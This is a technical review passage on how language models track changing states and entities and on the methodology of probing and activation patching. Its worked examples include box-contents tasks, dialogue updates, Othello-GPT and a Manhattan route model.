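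Removal is harder to study because success means that a word stays out of the answer. The researchers compared the logits at the last token with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's logit much less, so that logit fell relative to the others. This relative drop also occurred when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

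The model seems to mark an object as gone without regard to the box, so the mark is closer to "the jar was removed" than to "the jar was removed from Box 2". Probes found information about the removal at two tokens of the removal sentence, the object and the box number. When the researchers erased the probes' directions only at the object token in early layers, the object returned to the model's answer. Erasing them only at the box number did not bring it back.

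In the original dataset each object is in only one box, so this shortcut always works. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt in which it should fail, with 300 examples of each, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Operation and question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, although it is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
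| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat prompt is a slightly unfair test, since a reader might take "Box 0" for a mistake and remove the hat anyway. The pill prompt doesn't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag at a single layer restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of failures on these two kinds of prompt, which is good evidence that the tag causes many of those failures.

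The same repair worked in only 24 per cent of CodeLlama's failures on the peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the peach returned after it was removed. The larger model almost always got this right, so it must have some way to override the tag. Tang and colleagues did not find the full circuit that connects the tag to the answer.

### Old and new values in dialogue

A value can also change during a conversation, as when a customer books a table for six o'clock and then asks for seven. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied how eight instruction-tuned models handle such changes, using 304 updates from 258 dialogues. They trained probes to choose between the old and the new value, so guessing would be right half the time.

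| Where the probe reads | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|
| The old value's own mention | .868 to .898 |
| The new value's own mention | .885 to .941 |
| The decision site, just before the model acts | .477 to .576 |

The old value was bound to survive at the point where the text mentions it. The result at the decision site is more informative, because the model could have stored the current value there. On a second set of dialogues, in which only a final cue decides between the values, probes at the decision site did little better (.510 to .591).

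The models may still be able to distinguish the current value from the old one. Llama-70B picked the valid value in both dialogues of a constructed pair 72.1 per cent of the time, against 2.7 per cent for Qwen-7B. The timing of retrieval may explain part of the gap between probes and behaviour. A probe for the exact value scored .182 to .313 at the decision site. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the field to fill in, such as the booking time, the same probe scored .618 to .942 at that name. As in the lookback experiments, the model retrieves the value once the text specifies what to retrieve.

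Outdated mentions also continue to influence the output. Dokme and Heck compared dialogues that have the same value in the same place and differ only in whether a later cue makes it outdated. They blocked later tokens from attending to the value and measured how much its log-probability fell relative to the rival value's. The average drop was 14.66 when the value was current and 6.31 when it was outdated. Some drop is unavoidable when a value's only mention is blocked, but the smaller drop for outdated values shows that an update weakens the old mention's influence without eliminating it. Four turns after an update, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

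### When the old value wins

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines stale binding as answering with an old value of the right variable. In the paper's simplest test, a text reassigns one variable several times among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect with no reassignments, but got worse as old values accumulated in texts of the same length. It returned an old value in 331 of its 333 failures and copied some other value from the text in the other two.

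Stronger models can handle more reassignments without returning an old value. GPT-4o made this error a few times with 64 old values. With 256, it returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

The researchers tested frontier models on logs of 2,048 operations that rotate items among 16 slots. Some of the operations were cancelled or had no effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the item in a given slot for 9 of 40 logs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was right for 18 logs, wrong for 13, and ran out of output space on the other nine. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they were given the final contents of the slots instead of the log. Both companies have since released newer models.

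All 13 wrong answers from Opus named an item that had once been in the slot. This is weak evidence of stale binding, because after so many rotations nearly every item will have passed through nearly every slot. In one failure that Guo and colleagues checked line by line, Opus followed the item correctly through 210 moves before misreading a rotation. This looks more like a slip in a long calculation than like the errors of Qwen2.5-7B. In another test, four reasoning models had to make a purchasing or scheduling decision after its requirements changed. They chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The other responses were invalid, cut off or failed, and none was an outdated choice.

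Guo and colleagues probed the activations of smaller models on dialogues in which a user changes preferences, such as a meal style, and then asks for the current one. Even when the model answered with an old value, a probe on the last token's final-layer vector gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, it gave only 3 to 6 per cent. This is compatible with the weak probes at Dokme and Heck's decision site, because in Guo and colleagues' dialogues the question had already named the variable.

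The current value had therefore reached the last token, but an old one still won. Guo and colleagues offer a simple model of this competition, with a single attention layer that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current value has the attention score $s_c$ and the *k* old values have scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})}=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

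Suppose that the current value scores 2 points more than each old one. It outweighs any single old value by 7.4 to 1, but eight old values together slightly outweigh it, by 8 to 7.4. The current value is still more likely than any one of them, so a model that always outputs the most likely word, as in most of these tests, would answer correctly. Dilution alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, and some old value must also score higher than the current one. The researchers found heads where this happens in Pythia-160M, a small model. In one of them, the current value scored 1.86 points above the highest-scoring old value when the model answered correctly, and 6.31 points below it when the model answered with an old value.

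Interventions support this explanation. An attention head finds a token by comparing a query vector with the token's key vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers replaced the keys at the old mentions in the failed run with those from a matching successful run. This closed 49 per cent of the gap in answer scores between the two runs, whereas patching the key at the current mention made the error worse. In a separate test, they shifted attention from the old mentions to the current one, which corrected 395 of 467 old-value answers in Llama-3.1-8B and left all its correct answers intact. The method relied on a parser to identify the current mention, so the test shows that the model can use the right value, but not that it can identify it.

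### Two entities at one token

A single token can also carry facts about two entities. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." At Bob's tokens, their probe could read both Bob's trait and Alice's. Bob's trait is in what they call the current-entity slot, and Alice's is in the prior-entity slot. The two slots use nearly unrelated directions in the stream (their probe weights had a correlation of .11), so the direction for "tall" depends on whether it describes the current character or the previous one.

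The model uses the prior-entity slot only for some questions. When Bogdan and Lindsey patched Bob's tokens to change the information they hold about Alice, the answer to "Who came after Alice?" shifted. The same kind of patch had almost no effect on whether the model reported a tall character in the list or which name it gave for that character, because it read Alice's own tokens for those questions.

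This limit may not apply to the strongest models. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" has to be linked to two people at once. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on questions about such sentences, and several much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, but the researchers could not examine how they did it.

### A full update or a redirect at the question

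Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, tested whether models update their record as soon as a fact changes. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then swap the contents of R and S in the text and ask the model what is in R.

Under a full update, the model would rewrite the links right after the swap, so that R goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Under retrieval-conditioned rebinding, it keeps the original links and stores the swap as an instruction. Suppose the original pairs have binding IDs 0 (R and the rabbit), 1 (S and the sock) and 2 (T and the toy). A question about R starts from ID 0, the swap redirects it to ID 1, and the model fetches the object originally bound to ID 1, the sock. A question about S would likewise lead from ID 1 to ID 0 and the rabbit.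 A question about T would still lead to ID 2 and the toy, because the swap doesn't involve that box.

If the full stop after the swap sentence held a complete new record, patching it from another prompt should change the answers for all three boxes. In Gemma-2-9B it affected only the box in the patched prompt's question. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for every box. This favours rebinding, although a patch at a single token could miss a record spread over several.

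Oh and Demberg then traced the attention heads involved. The model answered 89 per cent of questions correctly with only 38 of its 672 heads active and the rest set to their average output, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads selects the position to read from. When the researchers patched in this group's attention pattern from a donor prompt whose answer was in the first position, the logit of the rabbit, the first object in the recipient prompt, rose by 6.79, while the logit of the donor's answer rose by 0.26.

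They found similar circuits in Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with differences in detail. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the binding ID in either the heads' queries or their keys redirected attention. Changing both together cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match the binding IDs in queries and keys. In the Llama models, most of the effect came from changing the keys, and changing both did not cancel it.

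*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives evidence of step-by-step updating in a different kind of task. Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned models to follow sequences of permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. The models combined neighbouring permutations layer by layer until each position held the state up to that point. Some first computed the parity (whether the reordering amounts to an even or odd number of swaps), then the remaining information needed to identify the state.

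Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the text. A box prompt contains the answer word, and every operation names the object it affects, so the model can answer by finding and copying that word. A list of permutations doesn't state the final order, so the model has to compute it.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction more formally, separating tasks in which each update writes a fixed value from harder ones in which variables interact. "Put the watch into Box 2" writes a value regardless of what other boxes hold, so a model loses little by working out the contents only once the question appears. After a swap, the contents of one box depend on what was in the other, so a model has to follow a long chain of swaps in order.

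Written answers show a similar divide. According to *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), when people move along a line by a given number of places, models tend to track a person by adding up only that person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This shortcut fails when people swap places, and the weaker models lose track of who is where.

Oh and Demberg tested at most one relevant swap and one unrelated swap, so their circuit may not extend to long chains. In the logs with 2,048 operations, Claude Opus 4.8 described tracing the queried slot backwards in all 31 answers it completed, which avoids keeping a full record of the slots. In six of the nine answers that ran out of space, it had begun to simulate all 16 slots from the start.

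## Recovering a world state with probes

In the box experiments, probes at the last token could recover the contents of the box in question but not the contents of every box. Researchers have had more success with small transformers trained only on the moves of one board game or on routes through one city. They know the true state after every move, so they can check exactly what a probe gets right. However, they disagree about what an accurate probe shows.

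### Criteria for a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives criteria that experiments can test. The criteria concern a network's activations, not its accuracy. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up moves in a table, but it would be odd to say that the program has a model of the game.

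Suppose that the world is in state $w$ (an Othello board) and that the network receives an observation of it, $\alpha(w)$ (the moves so far). Cut the network at some layer, so that the part before the cut, $f_1$, computes the activations and the part after it, $f_2$, turns them into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$ satisfies

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w)$$

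where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the colour of the disc on each square. In practice $g$ is a probe, and "simple" usually means linear. Without this restriction the definition would say almost nothing, since a powerful enough probe can work out the state by itself.

Further conditions exclude cases that satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons:

| Condition | What has to hold | What it excludes |
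|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads the state from the input | A state that the input already displays |
| Emergent | No equally simple function reads the state from the output | A task that asks for the state directly |
| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on the state that $g$ reads | Information that the network never uses |

In a transformer, a full cut consists of every token's vector at one layer. Most probes read only one of those vectors, so they can miss a state that is present at the layer but stored at other tokens. The equation needs to hold only approximately, so a network can meet the criteria and still rely partly on shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose models to have at most local world models, which operate for only some kinds of input.

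### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore flip discs several squares away, and the same disc can flip many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained the model again. Its error rate on the full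 range of games was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

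Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that changing the labels was enough to make a linear probe work on Othello-GPT. The model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both, so a disc's role depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never got much above 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty".

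The arithmetic explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *s* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

$$\text{colour}=s\cdot t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the model stores *s* along some direction, that direction indicates black on one move and white on the next, so over a whole game it has almost no correlation with colour. A linear probe can only add up its inputs and cannot multiply *s* by *t*. The hidden layer of the other probe can, which is probably how it recovered the colours. A linear probe that fails may thus be looking for the wrong variable in a stream that encodes a closely related one linearly.

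Part of the high score does not reflect anything the model learned. The input lists every square that a player has used, so a linear function of the input can already tell which squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that the probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first attention step. Identifying whose disc is on a square is harder, because it depends on the whole history of flips. Even so, a linear probe for the full board was right on 91 per cent of squares at the earliest layer, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe succeeds on an Othello model with only one layer.

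The board also seems to meet the remaining conditions. It counts as emergent because a list of legal moves doesn't reveal every disc, and as causal because edits along the probe's directions changed the model's moves to fit the edited board.

But a probe's accuracy on a square can depend on how long ago that square last changed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues grouped squares by how long they had been in their present state. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had changed some time ago, and worse on those that had just changed or had stayed the same for very long. They interpret this as a delay before the model registers a change, followed later by forgetting. Per-square accuracy also overstates how well probes recover the whole board, since a probe with 99.6 per cent accuracy still gets about one square wrong in every four boards.

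### An account based on many local rules

Othello-GPT can't keep track of a game as a person would, by updating the board after each move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, this would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the model has eight. It also can't read the board from the previous move's token, because the fully computed board appears there only in the later layers, too late for the early layers at the next token to use.

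On a rival account, the model combines many local rules, each of which is usually but not always right. For example, Othello-GPT appears to shift its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" in its first two layers if someone has played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the mistake. A probe at an early layer would give the wrong owner in such a case, even though it read the stream accurately.

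The order in which information appears across layers also suggests that the model does not choose moves from the full board alone. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the unembedding gave all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and simpler rules.

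The two accounts are compatible, because the model could use local rules to compute the board that the probes find. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat a world model as only a partial explanation of Othello-GPT's behaviour. The difference between the accounts matters most for unusual positions, where several local rules may fail together even though the probe did well on ordinary games.

### States spread over several layers

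A probe can also miss a state because no single layer contains all of it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives an example using a sequence of bits in groups of three. The first two bits of each group are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know where the groups begin. If the next bit after 0110 is 0, for example, it can't be the third bit of a group, because the 1 and 0 before it differ. Each new bit therefore changes the probabilities of the possible alignments. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

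Transformers trained on this sequence did not represent the belief states well in any single layer, but a linear regression could recover them from the concatenated activations of all layers. This is likely because different belief states can imply the same odds for the next bit. The differences matter for later bits, but the last layer only has to predict the next one, so the model can drop them before the output. In another process, called Mess3, the belief states could be read from individual layers, including the last.

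Joining the vectors from several layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes it easier to fit a state that the model doesn't represent. The fair baseline is therefore the joined layers of an untrained model rather than a single layer of the trained one.

### Controls for an overstated result

Comparing the trained model with an untrained one of the same design shows how much information the input and the architecture already provide, but some untrained baselines are much easier to beat than others. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of 34 to 37 per cent for a linear probe on an untrained Othello model. Always guessing "empty" would do better, at about 53 per cent. The untrained baseline of Li, Hopkins and colleagues was much higher, at about 73 per cent.

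Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of geography and of some social relations. If a probe finds such a map in a language model, the map may come from these counts rather than from anything the layers compute. One way to check is to train a second model on the same sequences with their tokens shuffled, which preserves which tokens occur together but destroys the order that determines the state. If a probe does equally well on both models, it is probably detecting co-occurrence.

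Shuffling the probe's labels tests only the probe. Researchers can also leave some states out of the probe's training data. For example, testing a probe on intersections it never saw in training is harder than testing it on new routes through familiar intersections. If a state tends to change as a text goes on, researchers should also test the probe at a fixed position, because it may be predicting the state from the token's position.

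### Bracket sequences and the limits of ablation

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) looked for information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They measured accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

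Linear probes could partly read the nesting depth (the number of brackets still open) from the residual stream. The correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.67 in the basic model. To test whether the model needs depth, the researchers removed the probe's directions from the stream,

$$h' = h - P_r h$$

where $P_r h$ is the part of the vector $h$ that lies in the *r* directions found by the probe. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, removing depth cost no accuracy. The researchers also stopped each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket in the second layer, and accuracy fell by 0.967, from almost perfect to almost zero. Blocking a random connection instead cost 0.014.

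They repeated the removal for the distance between brackets in the tree of nested pairs. Removing eight probe directions for distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. Random directions presumably did more damage because they overlap with the information about which type of bracket to close.

Information about depth and distance may well help to direct attention, even though the model no longer needs it afterwards. These results don't rule that out, because the probes read the output of the last layer, after the attention head has fetched the opening bracket. Removing information there can't affect how the head found the bracket. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe-aligned directions from the head's queries and keys, its attention to the correct bracket dropped by 0.778 with eight dimensions removed and by 0.890 with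 32. The result for eight is stronger evidence, because removing 32 of 64 dimensions would probably disturb any head.

An ablation thus tests only the components that come after it. The place that matters can also differ between models with the same design and training task. One additional model did the matching in the first layer and reached similar accuracy, as did one of four models trained on a simple test of subject–verb agreement. All these tasks require finding one earlier token, so models trained on them may rely more on a single decisive connection than models trained on tasks that combine several facts.

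### An incoherent map of Manhattan

The most detailed dispute about probes concerns a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a street map with 4,580 intersections and trained models on sequences that give an origin, a destination and then turns such as "N" or "SW". One 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 91 million random walks. It almost never predicted an illegal turn, and a linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection correctly 99 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for an untrained model.

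Vafa and colleagues argue that neither result is enough. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move, because the columns are almost never full. Legal next moves are therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the state, and comparing longer continuations is a better test.

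The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so the model should accept the same ones after each. The model trained on random walks scored only 0.50 out of 1. It scored 0.99 or higher on the opposite test, in which it had to distinguish routes that lead to different states.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. The model also completed only 51 per cent of its routes when the researchers replaced three quarters of its moves with the legal turn it rated least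 likely. They concluded that its internal map was incoherent.

### A faithful map with unreliable positions

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting directions identify the taxi's location. At layer 18, these directions correctly identified 99.6 per cent of intersections on at least 90 per cent of visits in new rides.

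They also tested whether the model represents the streets between intersections, not just the intersections themselves. Applying the unembedding to an intersection's average vector at layer 31 gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. They then trained probes to predict which intersection a given move would lead to. For starting intersections left out of training, the probes were right in 89.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent when the targets were shuffled.

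A linear regression on the intersection directions predicted the latitude and longitude of new intersections almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.988, where 1 is perfect). This result needs more caution because the regression still reached about 0.5 in an untrained model, which shows that the input alone carries a good deal of information about where places are. Beckmann and colleagues do not claim that the model uses these coordinates.

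They tested the causal role of position by moving the taxi within the activations. In each test, two intersections *X* and *T* were both one move from the destination, but in different directions. The taxi had just arrived at *X*. At layer 11, the researchers changed the stream vector *h* at the latest move to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the directions for the two intersections. If the model uses this code, it should now choose the move that leads from *T* to the destination.

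| Edit, on 200 test cases | Model chooses the move from *T* |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Directions of random intersections | 8% |
| Directions of *X* and *T* | 93% |

In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the model uses the position it represents. But the rides in this test were one move long, so the stream held almost no earlier positions that could contradict the new one.

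On longer rides, the model relies heavily on such earlier positions. After Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information at all past moves on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the current intersection could be read only 14.8 per cent of the time, down from 99.8 per cent. Leaving the last six positions intact was enough to restore 91.7 per cent. The model appears to update a running position rather than add up all the turns from the start. The outdated positions at earlier tokens are useful here, unlike the old contents of a box.

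### How a correct map leads to illegal moves

The model stores 4,516 intersection directions mostly within 244 of its 1,600 dimensions, so many of them overlap, and activating one partly activates others. This causes little trouble while the signal for the true intersection is strong. If that signal weakens and the activity of other intersections grows, a wrong intersection can influence the next move.

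This happens most often far from the training conditions. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. Only 5.4 per cent of the states in these rides were at least 60 moves into the ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination, but 57 per cent of the rides that left the map did so from such states. These states were about 50 times rarer in training.

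Overall, 8.5 per cent of rides included an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues sorted these cases by what was active just before the move. They then removed the activity of other intersections, kept the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much this reduced the probability of illegal moves.

| State just before the illegal move | Share of cases | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
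| A similar but wrong intersection is most active | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is most active, but others add illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active | 16% | 74% |

In the remaining 6 per cent, the model nearly always gave illegal moves a tiny probability and happened to sample one.

In all the cases in the second row, a probe that reports only the most likely intersection would be correct, yet the same vector contains other positions that push the model towards an illegal move. Such a probe would miss this conflict between values of one variable at a single site.

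Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When intersections were grouped by their legal moves, 91 per cent had a direction closer to the average of their own group than to the average of any of the other 103 groups. If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move will still be legal, and the earlier positions can then help it recover the right location.

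Beckmann and colleagues offer another explanation for the low compression score. In each of 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes led to the same decoded intersection. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away. The test requires the model to accept every move in 30 sampled continuations, so with a distant destination it mostly measures whether the model can follow a long route without losing track of its position.

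Finally, they added the direction of the true intersection after every move and repeated all three tests:

| Test | Original model | With the true position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Weak position signals therefore cause some but not all of the failures, since the last two scores are still well below perfect after the repair. The repair also supplies the correct position from outside, which the model would have to compute in normal use.

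The evidence suggests that this model has a largely faithful map but sometimes reads it at the wrong place. The control by Vafa and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it scattered errors at random, whereas the model's errors cluster in long rides and often come from particular wrong intersections. Their conclusion about behaviour still stands, because they define recovery of a world model by the sequences a model accepts. By that definition, a model that leaves the streets on long rides has not recovered the map, whatever its activations contain.

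### Accurate probes on models without a good map

Vafa and colleagues also trained models on shortest paths instead of random walks. In one of these models, a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time, nearly as often as in the random-walk model. However, the model completed only 6 per cent of its routes when the researchers forced a bad turn at one move in ten. Consistent with this poor performance, Beckmann and colleagues found that their average-based directions could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of the model's intersections, and that moving the taxi by editing its position worked in 27 per cent of cases.

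Vafa and colleagues report a similar contrast in Othello between the model trained on random games and one trained on championship games. The two scored similarly on the usual tests, including probes, but only the model trained on random games did well on compression and kept making legal moves after forced detours. There is a hint of this difference in the original probe results of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. Their best probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares for random games and 9.4 per cent for championship games, or about one wrong square per board against six.

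Beckmann and colleagues also compared ways of finding position directions in the shortest-path model. A trained linear probe read new positions with 92.3 per cent accuracy, against 53.9 per cent for the difference between averages. But moving the taxi with the probe's directions succeeded in only 20.5 per cent of cases, against 35.5 per cent with the difference between averages. Training rewards a probe for using any difference that separates the intersections, including differences the rest of the model ignores.

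## What each design of patching experiment can detect

Interventions can be misleading, just as probes can. Two sound patching experiments at the same site can point to opposite conclusions because the result depends on which run supplies the activation, how the two prompts differ, how the experimenter scores the output, and how much of the model the patch replaces.

### Denoising, noising and the recovery score

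A patching experiment starts with a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, in which some detail is changed so that the behaviour disappears. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean answer depends on the activation that was replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other.

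Researchers usually put the result of denoising on a common scale. If LD is the logit difference, the recovery score is

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit of *red* minus the logit of *blue* is +3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, a gap of 4. If a patch raises the difference in the corrupted run to +2, it restores 3 of those 4 points and scores 0.75. For noising, the score is the fraction of the gap that the patch destroys, so a patch that lowers the difference in the clean run from +3 to +2 scores 0.25.

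A patch that pushes the corrupted run down to −2 scores −0.25. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), a study of family-relation puzzles, sets negative scores to zero, so a patch that moves the output further from the clean answer looks the same as one that has no effect. The study also keeps only the stories in which the corruption changed the model's prediction, because the score means little when the two runs barely differ.

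Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole stream first, then single components, and finally single connections between components. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that even a component with a high score may only collect or amplify what earlier components wrote. Their method copies weights instead of activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, to look for where training stored an ability.

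### Two copies of a fact

Suppose a model stores the same fact at two tokens, A and B. In this table of invented numbers, the output is 4 when the model gives the clean answer and 0 when it doesn't.

| Run | Copy A | Copy B | Output if either copy is enough | Output if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| A denoised | clean | corrupted | 4 | 0 |
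| A noised | corrupted | clean | 4 | 0 |

If either copy is enough, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, denoising A restores the answer completely, while noising A has no effect. If the model needs both copies, which they call an AND gate, denoising A has no effect and noising A destroys the answer. They recommend denoising to find the parts of an OR gate and noising to find the parts of an AND gate.

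The results of the two experiments are compatible. Denoising A and noising B produce the same state, with A clean and B corrupted, but compare it with different baselines. Running only one of the experiments can mislead. For example, someone who only noises each copy in an OR gate in turn will conclude that neither token matters, although together the two tokens hold the only record of the fact. Recovery scores also aren't shares of a total, since both copies in an OR gate score 1.

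Ordinary text can create either arrangement. For example, a story might mention that the key is in the red box and later that Sam sees it in the red box, while the corrupted version has "big" in place of "red" both times. If one mention is enough for the model to name the colour, noising a single mention will show nothing and denoising it will restore *red*. (Had the corrupted version said "blue" instead, a patch would leave one red and one blue mention in the same run, and the result would depend on which of them the model prefers.)

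A stale value can create an AND gate. In the earlier text, a watch replaces a jar in Box 2. If the corrupted version instead ends "Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1," Box 2 still contains the jar. Tang and colleagues found that removing an object gives it a tag that keeps it out of the answer. Suppose the model answers "watch" only if the watch is linked to Box 2 and the jar is tagged. Denoising the last sentence creates the link, but the jar is still untagged, so the model still answers "jar" and the sentence appears irrelevant. Noising the same sentence in the clean run breaks the link, so the model no longer answers "watch" and the sentence appears essential.

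### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can trace only the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss components that only register that the answer is a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest using prompts with small differences when exploring a model, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis when checking a finished explanation.

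In 2023 there was little agreement on how to corrupt a prompt. Influential work on factual recall had added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared this with swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum", in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. It restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak with swapped subjects was a fifth to a half as high as with noise. The evidence that these layers recall facts therefore depended partly on how the prompt was corrupted.

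Results from a second task suggest a reason, which is that noise can disrupt attention heads as well as remove the information they need. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", largely because its name mover heads attend to her name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" moved their attention to "John", which is then the correct answer. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

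What patching detects also depends on which words the researchers corrupt. When they corrupted the second "John", patching found at most one of the three name movers, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

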